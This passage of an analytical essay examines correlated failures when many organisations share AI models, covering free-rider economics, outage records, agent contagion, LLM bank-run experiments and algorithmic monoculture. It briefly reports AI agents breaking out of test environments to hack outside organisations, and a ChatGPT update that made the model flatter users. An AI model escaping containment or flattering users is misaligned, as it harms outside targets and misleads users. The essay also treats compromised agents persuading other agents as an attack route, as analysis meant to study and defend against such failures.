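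Companies that create a shared standard have even less control over what others build on it. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol and got past security checks in software from AWS. They reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but not yet for many of those they had disclosed privately. Anthropic cannot repair other companies' programs by improving its models.

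The objection about developers therefore covers shared defects in models that the developer still controls. It doesn't cover faults in the products around the model, or faults that appear only when two working parts are combined, like the misread cautious wording in the triage case. It also doesn't cover harm from a model that works correctly, such as the loss of trainee jobs, which a software update can't reverse.

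One objection to the argument is that a government could remove a systemic risk alone, because it has power over all the other actors. It could require every hospital to keep a backup procedure, or ban a dangerous product. This objection is strong where the government has authority over the companies involved, but in finance it often does not. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the EU authorities responsible for financial stability cannot regulate AI suppliers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Those authorities can set rules only for the banks that use AI.

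Even a government with complete legal authority depends on others to carry out its orders. A rule that all 40 hospitals must have a backup protects patients only once the hospitals have bought the equipment and trained the nurses. The government also needs to know what to order, and the companies have much of that knowledge. So a government can sometimes ensure that a risk is removed, but it will rarely remove it alone.

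### Paying for a benefit that others share

Suppose ten firms depend on the same AI supplier. Each can pay €3 million to keep a fallback supplier ready. A firm with a fallback can keep working through an outage, which spares the others delays and extra work. Each fallback saves €10 million in total, or €1 million for each of the ten firms, including the one that paid for it.

Whatever the other nine firms do, a firm that pays spends 3 and gains only 1 from its own payment, which leaves it 2 worse off than if it had not paid. If all ten pay, each gains 10 for its 3 and is 7 better off, but a firm that keeps its money while the other nine pay is 9 better off. If each firm considers only its own accounts, none of them pays, and all ten forgo the gain of 7. Economists call a benefit of this kind a public good, because people enjoy it whether or not they have helped to pay for it.

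The example depends on the equal split. If the payer kept more than 3 of the 10, it would buy the fallback for its own benefit, and many real precautions are like that. A hospital that can sort patients without the assistant protects its own patients first, and neighbouring hospitals benefit mainly because it doesn't send them its overflow.

A dominant firm may also keep enough of the benefit to act alone. If a firm with 40% of the market receives 40% of the saving, it gains 4 for the 3 it spends, so it will pay even if nobody else does. This argument works well for losses that fall on companies in proportion to their size, such as business lost in an outage, but poorly for losses that fall on patients, job applicants or the public. A company that sells 90% of all triage assistants loses nothing when a patient is treated late unless a court, a regulator or a customer makes it pay. A company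 of that size may also be the single point of failure that others are worried about.

Small firms can get the same result by acting together. If four of the ten agree to pay, each pays 3 and gets a benefit of 4, even though the other six get the same benefit without paying. The difficulty is that each of the four would still rather be among the firms that don't pay.

### Why careless neighbours make care less worthwhile

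In the fallback example, a firm's own payment is worth 1 to it whatever the others do. Sometimes what a firm gains from protecting itself also depends on what others do. Kunreuther and Heal studied such cases, beginning with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in may still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Its own screening is worth less as more of its partners skip theirs.

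Their version for computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others, uses five quantities:

- n is the number of firms.
- c is what protection costs one firm.
- L is the loss if a firm suffers damage. A second attack on the same firm adds nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an unprotected firm suffers damage that starts on its own premises.
- q is the chance that an unprotected firm passes damage on to any particular other firm.

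Protection removes the danger that starts at home but does nothing about damage from outside. For a firm with no connections, protection is therefore worth pL, the chance of damage times its size. Now add one unprotected neighbour. With probability q, damage arrives from the neighbour anyway and the firm has spent its money in vain. Its protection makes a difference only in the remaining cases, so it is worth pL(1 − q). If all n − 1 other firms are unprotected, the firm has to escape damage from every one of them, and it gains from protecting itself only if

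c < pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

In an example with 20 firms, each firm loses 100 if damage occurs, with a 10% chance of damage from inside and a 5% chance of damage from each neighbour. An isolated firm would pay up to 10 for protection, but a firm with 19 unprotected neighbours would pay at most 10 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 3.8. This maximum falls towards zero as the number of firms grows.

| Unprotected firms among the other 19 | What protection is worth to the firm |
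|---|---|
| 19 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 10 |

Suppose protection costs a firm 5. If every other firm has it, buying it spares the firm an expected loss of 10, so it pays. If no other firm has it, protection reduces the firm's expected loss by only 3.8, so it declines. Both situations are stable because no firm can do better by changing its choice alone. When every firm is protected, each pays 5 and suffers no damage, but when none is, each has an expected loss of about 66. A single firm that bought protection in the second situation would raise its expected cost to about 67.

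In the fallback example, each firm would rather let the others pay. Here, if the price is between 3.8 and 10, a firm wants to do whatever the others do, so a credible assurance that they will protect themselves is enough to persuade it to do the same. If protection cost 12, assurances would not help, because no firm would buy it even if its neighbours were perfectly protected. All 20 firms would still be much better off if something forced them all to buy it.

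A government is well suited to providing either the assurance or the force. Kunreuther and Heal show that where both outcomes are stable, a rule requiring protection can leave every firm better off, including those that would never have volunteered. A fine for unprotected firms would also work. It need not be large, and if it succeeded, no firm would have to pay it. If protection costs 5, a fine above about 1.2 would make it worthwhile even for a firm that expected no other firm to protect itself.

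How much of this applies to AI depends on how the damage spreads. In the airline version, a bomb can explode on only one plane, so the danger from each airline is divided among its partners. With the same numbers, the value of protection falls only from 10 to about 9.5. Companies whose AI agents can act inside one another's systems would be more like the computer network, because a compromised agent could do damage in many places.

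When a shared model goes down, all 40 hospitals lose their assistant at once, but the failure doesn't spread from one hospital to another, so the outage fits neither version. In the formula q is zero, and a backup is worth the full pL to a hospital however careless the other 39 are. The worry that others' carelessness will make a hospital's own precautions pointless is therefore a poor reason to go without a backup.

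The model also assumes that firms are identical and know all the probabilities, but hardly anyone knows p or q for AI systems. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms that differ from one another. A firm can also sometimes guard against its neighbours' failures. When Kunreuther and Heal wrote, one airline, El Al, screened bags transferred from other carriers. A company can similarly check what arrives from other companies' AI systems before acting on it, though this costs money and takes time.

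### Unequal duties and first movers

None of this means that all actors are equally responsible. The firms in the 20-firm example have equal roles only because they are identical in the model. In the triage case, the developer can correct a flaw for 40 hospitals, while a nurse can overrule only one suggestion at a time. If duties depend on what each actor can see and change, they will be very uneven. The Knight essay, for example, recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI but not systemic risks, which a single hospital or bank is badly placed to judge.

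It can still make sense for some firms to act first. In the 20-firm example where protection costs 5, once six firms have protected themselves, the other 14 gain by following. Each then has only 13 unprotected neighbours, so protection is worth 5.1 to it. Each of the first six loses about 0.1 until the others follow, but eventually saves about 61.

Acting first is harder to justify to shareholders in the fallback example, because the other firms have no reason to follow and the firm that pays stays 2 worse off. But the ten firms together are 7 better off than if that firm had done nothing.

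## How separate organisations that share a model fail together

Suppose each of 100 organisations loses its AI system on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, no organisation fails on about 37% of days, five or more fail on the same day about once in ten months, and ten or more do so about once in 36,000 years. If all 100 instead run on one model and fail only when it does, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together on 1% of days and none fail on the rest.

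No organisation could tell from its own records whether the others failed on the same days, since it would fail on one day in a hundred either way. Simultaneous failures matter most to organisations that rely on one another in an emergency. A hospital whose triage assistant fails can send patients to neighbouring hospitals, but not if their assistants have failed at the same time.

Failures can coincide through three channels. In a common shock, one event hits everyone who depends on the same thing. The event could be an outage, a faulty update, the developer's withdrawal of a model, or a security flaw that works against every customer. In contagion, a failure passes from one system to the next, as when a hijacked AI agent sends harmful instructions to the agents it works with. In the third channel, organisations react alike to the same news and make its effects worse. For example, many funds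 sell an asset, its price drops, and the drop prompts more selling. The channels need different remedies. Cutting the connections between 40 hospitals' computers stops contagion, but a fault in the model they all rent could still affect all of them.

### What a shared shock does to the worst cases

An average does not show whether failures are independent or shared, so risk managers also look at expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases. On the worst 5% of days, an average of about 3.4 of the 100 organisations are down if failures are independent, compared with 20 if the organisations share a model. The shared-model average is 20 because all 100 organisations fail on one of the worst five days in every hundred, and none fail on the other four.

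Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out what happens as the number of users grows. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, though the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They write about AI agents that share a model, but the arithmetic is the same for organisations. Each one suffers two kinds of harm:

- With probability p, a shared shock does harm M to all of them at once.
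- Separately, each has troubles of its own, which average m and are independent of everyone else's.

The number t marks where the worst cases begin, so t = 0.95 means the worst 5%. As the number of organisations grows, the average harm per organisation in those cases approaches

Mp/(1 − t) + m

as long as p is no larger than 1 − t.

Suppose a shared shock has a 1% chance of occurring in each period (p = 0.01) and adds 1 unit to the average harm per organisation (M = 1), on top of the 0.02 units expected from the organisations' separate troubles (m = 0.02). In 1,000 periods there are about 10 shocks. The worst 5% of periods (t = 0.95) are those 10, with average harm of 1.02, and 40 ordinary ones, with 0.02. Their harm totals 11, an average of 0.22 per period, compared with an expected 0.03 across all periods. Adding organisations cannot push the average for the worst periods below 0.22, because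 only their separate troubles average out. Without the shared shock, it would fall towards 0.02 as the group grew.

Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulation. With a 3% chance of a shock and m = 0.15, the formula predicts a floor of 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18. The simulated value for a group of 2,048 agents was 0.752. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real AI systems, and they stress that all their parameters are illustrative.

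The floor also depends on how far into the tail t is set. If t is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the worst cases are the shocks alone, and the floor rises from 0.22 to 1.02. The larger number is the better measure of how bad the day of a failure would be.

The formula does not show that sharing a model is a mistake. It takes M, p and m as given, but a good shared model might lower m for everyone compared with 100 mediocre ones, and some organisations would accept a rare bad day in return. An emergency department cannot make up for a lost afternoon the way an online shop usually can. The floor also drops if fewer organisations are exposed. If only half of them used the model, it would be 0.12, provided the others' models did not fail at the same moment (the next section covers whether different models err alike).

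Nagaraj and Lee give a group of triage assistants built on the same clinical model as one example of systems that can cause irreversible harm. Applying their illustrative numbers to this example gives a 3% chance that an update is bad, and a bad update raises an assistant's probability of causing such harm from 1% to 50%. If every assistant takes the update, the floor is about 0.30. It falls to about 0.16 if only half of them take it, or if a safeguard removes half of the extra danger in advance, for instance by requiring a clinician to approve some of the riskiest decisions. Auditing decisions afterwards leaves the floor at about 0.30.

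That last result follows from the assumption that checks come only after the harm is done. The assumption holds for each patient, but a bad update may harm patients over several days. If two hospitals notice on the first morning and the developer withdraws the update by noon, most later patients avoid harm. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of timing. Timing is also the reason to release an update to a few customers before the rest, which they recommend for agents that write and deploy software.

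### When one failure causes another

A shared model can help a failure to spread, because an attack that works on one company's agent will probably work on another company's agent if both run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee borrow the mathematics of epidemics here. Let b be the average number of other systems that one compromised system goes on to compromise: the number it has connections to, multiplied by the chance that the attack gets through each connection. If b is below 1, an outbreak dies out after a few systems. Above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible, and the share of all systems that it reaches, S, satisfies

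S = 1 − e^(−bS)

The equation is based on the chance that a system escapes the attack. When a share S of all systems is compromised, each system has on average bS contacts that would pass the attack on to it. The chance that a system has no such contacts is e^(−bS), which must equal the share of systems that escape, 1 − S.

At b = 1.5, a large outbreak reaches about 58% of systems. Dividing the systems into four unconnected groups confines an outbreak that starts in one group to that group, so it reaches only about 15% of all systems.

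| Average number of systems that each one compromises (b) | Share reached, all connected | Share reached, four isolated groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 15% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 20% |

The table shows the size of outbreaks that take off, but many die out early. At b = 1.5, an outbreak from a random starting point has a 42% chance of doing so.

The 15% cap applies only to an outbreak with a single origin. An attacker who starts one in each of the four groups can reach 58% again, and Nagaraj and Lee think AI will make it easier to find several ways in. The groups also have to be separate in every respect that matters. If security staff cut the shared passwords and network connections between agents but still let them read one another's messages, a compromised agent can persuade the others to do something harmful. If each compromised agent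 spreads the attack to an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and 0.4 through persuasion, an outbreak through either route alone would die out, but together they make 1.2, enough for an outbreak that reaches 31%. Adding the two numbers is valid only if an agent compromised by persuasion can also spread the technical attack. If it can't, the combined number is closer to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out.

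The equation assumes a very large number of systems connected at random. Real networks have hubs, which usually make it easier for outbreaks to start spreading. According to Nagaraj and Lee, such details affect the threshold's exact value but not whether one exists, and they do not estimate b for any real system. They expect little contagion among triage assistants, and more among agents that share code repositories or payment systems.

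### Reactions that feed on one another

Organisations can make a crisis worse even when their AI systems have no faults, if the systems all respond to trouble in the same way. In Nagaraj and Lee's simplest version, each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average behaviour to its own. This multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.5 the floor of 0.22 doubles to 0.44. Such imitation amplifies a shock but does not create one. In a large group with no shared shock, it raises the average harm without making the worst periods stand out.

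The result changes if agents imitate one another more under stress. In one example, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful, and average harm in the worst 5% of periods is 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. No two agents in this example share a model, so using a greater variety of models would not help.

Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that λ rises under stress. The nearest evidence they cite is an experiment in which Hansen and Lee had language models play a trading game that finance professionals had played before. The models were less inclined to follow the crowd than the professionals, acting on their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51%. But models instructed to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when that was profitable, so the tendency depends partly on the deployer's instructions.

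Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested how AI investors behave in something like a bank run. The article appeared in the research bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB), but the views are the four economists' own. Each AI investor holds shares in a fund and must decide whether to cash them in. If the economy is strong enough, the fund survives even if every investor cashes in, and if the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do. In between, the outcome depends on what the investors expect one another to do.

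Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action earns the most. They all cashed in, even when the economy was strong and they had no reason to. Leaving the fund always brought a small return, while staying brought nothing if the fund defaulted. Each default during training lowered the value the algorithms attached to staying, until they all left and were worse off for it.

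Language models did not panic in this way. None of them cashed in when the economy was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, they split because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, although they were identical and had the same instructions. One model can therefore give different answers to the same question, which counts against the simple version of the monoculture worry. But when Anand and colleagues gave each language model a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength, their beliefs converged and they acted alike. Real investors usually have such private information.

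*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes an experiment in which 15 language-model depositors had 12 rounds to leave their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakened it for those who stayed. It would have survived if they had all stayed. Seven models were tested in five runs each. The bank failed in 77% of all runs, and in every run with four of the models. In a similar game, where lenders could renew a company's loans or demand repayment, 83% of runs ended in failure.

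The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues set the bank's finances so that its survival depended on the depositors' choices. This corresponds to the middle range in the fund experiment, where language models were unpredictable too. Their depositors also watched the bank weaken from round to round. Each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and the program used that probability to draw the action at random. A depositor that stated only 5% every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. The 77% therefore does not indicate how often real banks would fail.

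All the depositors in each run used the same model, so the experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that capable models can ruin a bank together, but not that sharing a model was the cause. It does suggest a remedy, because the failure rate dropped from 77% to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to staying. Letting the bank pay depositors to stay also helped, but it attracted fewer of the early commitments that mattered.

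### Outages and faulty updates since 2024

Most actual common shocks have come from the infrastructure around AI models. The table lists some of the largest from 2025, with the 2024 CrowdStrike failure for comparison.

| Event | Duration | Scale | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | Withdrawn after 78 minutes; repairs took days | About 8.5 million Windows machines | Ordinary security software, no AI model |
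| ChatGPT update, 25 April 2025 | About four days | ChatGPT's users, in the hundreds of millions | The model, which began to flatter users and agree with them too readily |
| OpenAI outage, 10 June 2025 | More than ten hours | ChatGPT and companies that use OpenAI's API | The servers that run the models |
| Weaker answers from Claude, August and September 2025 | Several weeks | In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model | Infrastructure, but the effect was worse answers |
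| AWS outage, 20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | Well over a thousand companies | Infrastructure: a database service's network address went missing |
| Cloudflare outage, 18 November 2025 | About three hours for most traffic, nearly six in all | Many large websites, including ChatGPT and X | Network software, which crashed on an oversized data file |

The CrowdStrike outage continued after the company corrected the faulty file, because machines that had crashed could not download the correction. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such files in stages.

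Only the ChatGPT update of April 2025 was clearly a fault in a general-purpose model. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, partly by giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. The results of tests before release looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was off. After release, the model praised bad ideas and validated angry or impulsive feelings, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

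Two of the other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic traced Claude's weaker answers to three bugs in the systems that route requests and generate text. The model itself had not changed, but a customer could not have known that. Cloudflare's software crashed because a database change had doubled the size of a file, which the software then could not load. The file was meant for a machine-learning model that detects automated visitors, but the crash was not caused by an error in the model's predictions.

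The Cloudflare outage also made ChatGPT hard to reach, even though OpenAI's models were working normally. It affected Anthropic's chatbot Claude as well, so someone who kept one chatbot as a backup for the other could have lost both. A hospital that arranges a fallback therefore has to check which network and cloud services the two products share, as well as which models they use.

Outages are a limited guide to model faults because everyone notices an outage, while a model fault can go unnoticed. If nurses' AI assistant stops working, they switch to paper forms, but if it keeps working and underrates chest pain, they carry on using it. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of Claude's weaker answers, partly because its routine tests had not picked up what users were complaining about.

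Some incidents in 2026 came from models' own behaviour. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, notes several cases in which, according to the developers, AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. These were not correlated failures in the sense used here, because each incident affected particular targets. But if a developer released such an agent unchanged, it might behave the same way for many customers.

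### What financial authorities found in 2026

An ECB study published in November, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), found that institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score credit, detect fraud and manage portfolios, and their growing reliance on a few providers could amplify risks across the financial system, EconoTimes reports in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

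When banks use the same model for different tasks, their risk of failing together depends on the fault. An outage stops both credit scoring and fraud detection. A model that misreads one kind of payment record might disrupt fraud detection without affecting credit scoring. A supervisor who asks banks only what they use AI for would miss the outage risk, and one who asks only who supplies it could overestimate the danger from subtler faults.

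The ECB warned in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which included the study, that rising cyber threats and "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" add to operational risk. It also raised a separate concern about AI companies as investments, because their share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts and they are taking on more debt. A slump in those shares could hurt many banks at once even if every model worked perfectly, so it counts as an ordinary financial shock.

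The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, focused on cyberattacks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. He called the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk the most immediate concern and asked governments to support the models' safe release (FSB, 2026). According to Muncaster, who quotes more of the letter, Bailey also warned that such models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks and so undermine confidence across the whole system, especially because financial firms depend on "highly concentrated third-party service providers".

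Here an attacker uses a working model against victims that share the flawed software or the company that hosts it, whereas in the usual case the organisations share a model that fails. Banks could therefore be exposed to this danger without using any AI themselves.

Bailey's advice covers disruption that hits several firms or a shared supplier at once. He wants firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing installed. He also expects more security flaws and faster patching, and warns of new problems if firms' testing and recovery procedures cannot keep up. A company that rushes a patch to every customer may skip the staged release that would have limited the CrowdStrike failure.

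Neither the ECB nor the FSB reported a crisis caused by an AI model. They based their warnings on how concentrated the suppliers are and on what the models can now do.

### No model fault has yet caused a crisis

A sceptic can fairly object that general-purpose models have been in wide use since late 2022 without a fault in one bringing down a financial system, a hospital network or anything comparable. The failures that have grounded planes and taken websites offline came from ordinary software.

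The record is too short to show much about how likely such a crisis is. If the chance were 20% a year, four years would still pass without one about 41% of the time, and at 10% a year, about 66% of the time. The early years are even weaker evidence about the present, because few organisations then relied on these models for anything urgent. Nagaraj and Lee describe the same difficulty. An operator may have seen one event that hit all its agents, or none, so the most important number in their model is the hardest to estimate. They suggest trying a range of assumptions instead of trusting a single figure.

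A weakness of this reply is that it would work for almost any disaster that has not happened yet. There is better evidence about the separate steps. The ChatGPT update showed that a fault in a model can get past a developer's tests and reach a huge number of people at once. Claude's bugs showed that worse answers can go unexplained for weeks. The missing step is a large group of organisations acting on a model's answers quickly, without checking them, in a matter where mistakes are hard to reverse. Most people who got flattering replies from ChatGPT could ignore them.

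The objection therefore holds best for how people have used AI so far. It gets weaker as deployers hand over more decisions to AI, and the 40 emergency departments are an example of where that could lead. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma" and warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

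Some precautions largely avoid the dilemma because they protect against failures that already happen. After the CrowdStrike and AWS outages, fallback procedures and staged updates would be worth having even if no model ever failed badly. Catching quiet errors instead requires someone to compare the model's suggestions with what later happened to the patients, across many hospitals, and in the triage case nobody holds both sets of records.

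## Whether using several different models helps

Organisations that share a model can fail together. Using different models reduces this risk to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In medicine, for example, a second model that errs on the same patients as the first is a poor check on it, even if another company trained it.

In a monoculture, many decision-makers use the same algorithm, while in a polyculture they use different ones. The terms come from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that everyone has planted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can lead to worse decisions even without a shock like this.

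### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

In the basic model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rely on its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or on a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking.

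Suppose there are three candidates, two strong and one weak. The numbers below are invented to show the mechanism.

| Where the weak candidate is ranked | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own recruiters | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The vendor's algorithm | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The algorithm is more accurate at assessing candidates. But if both firms use it, they hire its top two, so the weak candidate gets a job 55% of the time.

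If both firms use their own recruiters, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm chooses between the weak candidate and the remaining strong one. Its recruiters prefer the weak candidate 40% of the time, because they ranked that person either first (20%) or second, behind the candidate already hired (half of 40%). The second firm therefore hires the weak candidate in 32% of all cases (40% of 80%), which brings the total to 52%. This is lower than with the better algorithm because the second firm's recruiters can correct some of the first firm's mistakes, which a shared ranking cannot do.

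However, neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiters. The next table shows a firm's chance of hiring a strong candidate, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 74% | 71% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 85.5% | 72.5% |

Whatever the rival does, the algorithm improves the firm's chances. Both firms therefore buy it and end up at 72.5% instead of 74%.

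Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose and that would lower the total quality of their hires.

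The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In a case with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. Even when sharing causes a loss, a much better algorithm is still worth sharing. In the example above, the two firms would gain from sharing an algorithm that ranked the weak candidate last in half of cases.

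Later work is also fairly reassuring about total welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in this kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms use the information in a shared score strategically instead of simply following the score.

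### How alike different models' mistakes are

The recruiters in this example have an advantage because their mistakes are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models have the same advantage. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

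| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures differ because most of the Hugging Face questions offer ten options, while the HELM questions offer four. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

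Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. A hospital that buys the two best models from two companies may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

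Some of this agreement may arise simply because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of AI models agreed slightly less than the statistical model predicted.

That does not prove that the HELM models are independent, because the method infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated to one another. The correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that they cannot tell from the HELM data whether the models are independent. Among models on Hugging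 Face, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had developed the models than to what the models were good at, and they take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

For a hospital choosing a backup model, how often both models misjudge the same patient matters whatever the cause, even if it's only that some cases are difficult. The cause does, however, affect the remedy. If a case is hard because the nurse's notes leave something out, a third model won't help, but a blood test might.

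Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found similar agreement in forecasting. Three models from the GPT-4o generation, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the outcomes might have been in the models' training data, so Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. Excluding those questions barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78.

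However, the measure exaggerates how much the models share. Spiro subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast, so any surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models are unusually alike. But the baseline problem that Jo and colleagues describe applies here too.

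Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, human forecasts on the platform Metaculus moved towards the models' later answers. They also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most people, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

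People who use the same AI tool can still make different decisions. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to machine-learning competitions on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After AI coding assistants arrived, the code became more alike in details such as variable names. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a starting number for their random choices used 42. The overall approaches to the problems stayed as varied as before, which Burtch attributes to competitors choosing the method themselves and leaving the details to the assistant. Approaches might become less varied where people aren't rewarded for standing out, as they are on Kaggle, or where they let the assistant choose the method too.

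Deployers can also create some variety themselves. Gorecki and Hardt compared 50 language models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found real similarity between them, but also some differences that came from how the prompts were worded. Two hospitals that use the same model with different standing instructions might therefore not make all the same mistakes.

### People whom every firm rejects

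An average error rate can hide that the same few people bear all the errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022) call this outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, both would wrongly refuse 1% if their errors were independent. If the real share is 4%, the measure is 4.

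In experiments, models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on records of different people from the same source, although both sets of models were almost equally accurate. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it. Building on a shared general-purpose model had mixed effects. For example, image classifiers built on one shared model were less likely to fail the same people than classifiers trained from scratch, perhaps because the shared model had learned from much broader data.

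Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job description. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to score CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all 20 had used one ranking, it would have been 75%, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Using different models helped a great deal, but still shut out far more people than independent choices would have. Some of the applicants who got no interview may also have been unsuitable for the job.

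Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that such figures measure the wrong thing. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. Ten will be left without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Under a monoculture, the person the first firm ranks second becomes the next firm's top candidate, because the first firm has already hired its top choice. Rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. A polyculture would shut out fewer people only if it created more jobs.

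Critics can reply that a monoculture might shut out a whole social group, since a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against that group than 90 algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can lose out under a polyculture without any algorithm ranking them last. If each firm has one job and each algorithm ranks a different person first, someone ranked second by every algorithm gets no job. A polyculture is safer if every available algorithm is strongly biased against one group or another, but a monoculture can be safer if none is. Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to think either situation is more realistic, and add that bias is easier to find when a single ranking determines who gets hired.

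They also doubt that a monoculture would leave the same people unemployed year after year, because a sensible algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work. Many different algorithms could also keep producing the same overall result for each person, especially if their combined assessments are accurate.

A monoculture can benefit applicants. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 people competed for 30 jobs. When all the firms used one model, the people hired got employers they liked better, because the firms wanted the same candidates, who could then choose among them. Sending many applications also mattered less, which helps people who lack the time or money to apply widely. When the firms shared a model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when hiring decisions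 were random. The firms did worse, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired than when each firm used a recent model from a different company.

One disagreement is about whether an interview has value in itself. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of *Picking on the Same Person*, holds that an applicant whom no human considers has had no chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying a team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the title. They concede that an interview can bring practice and encouragement, but think it is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job.

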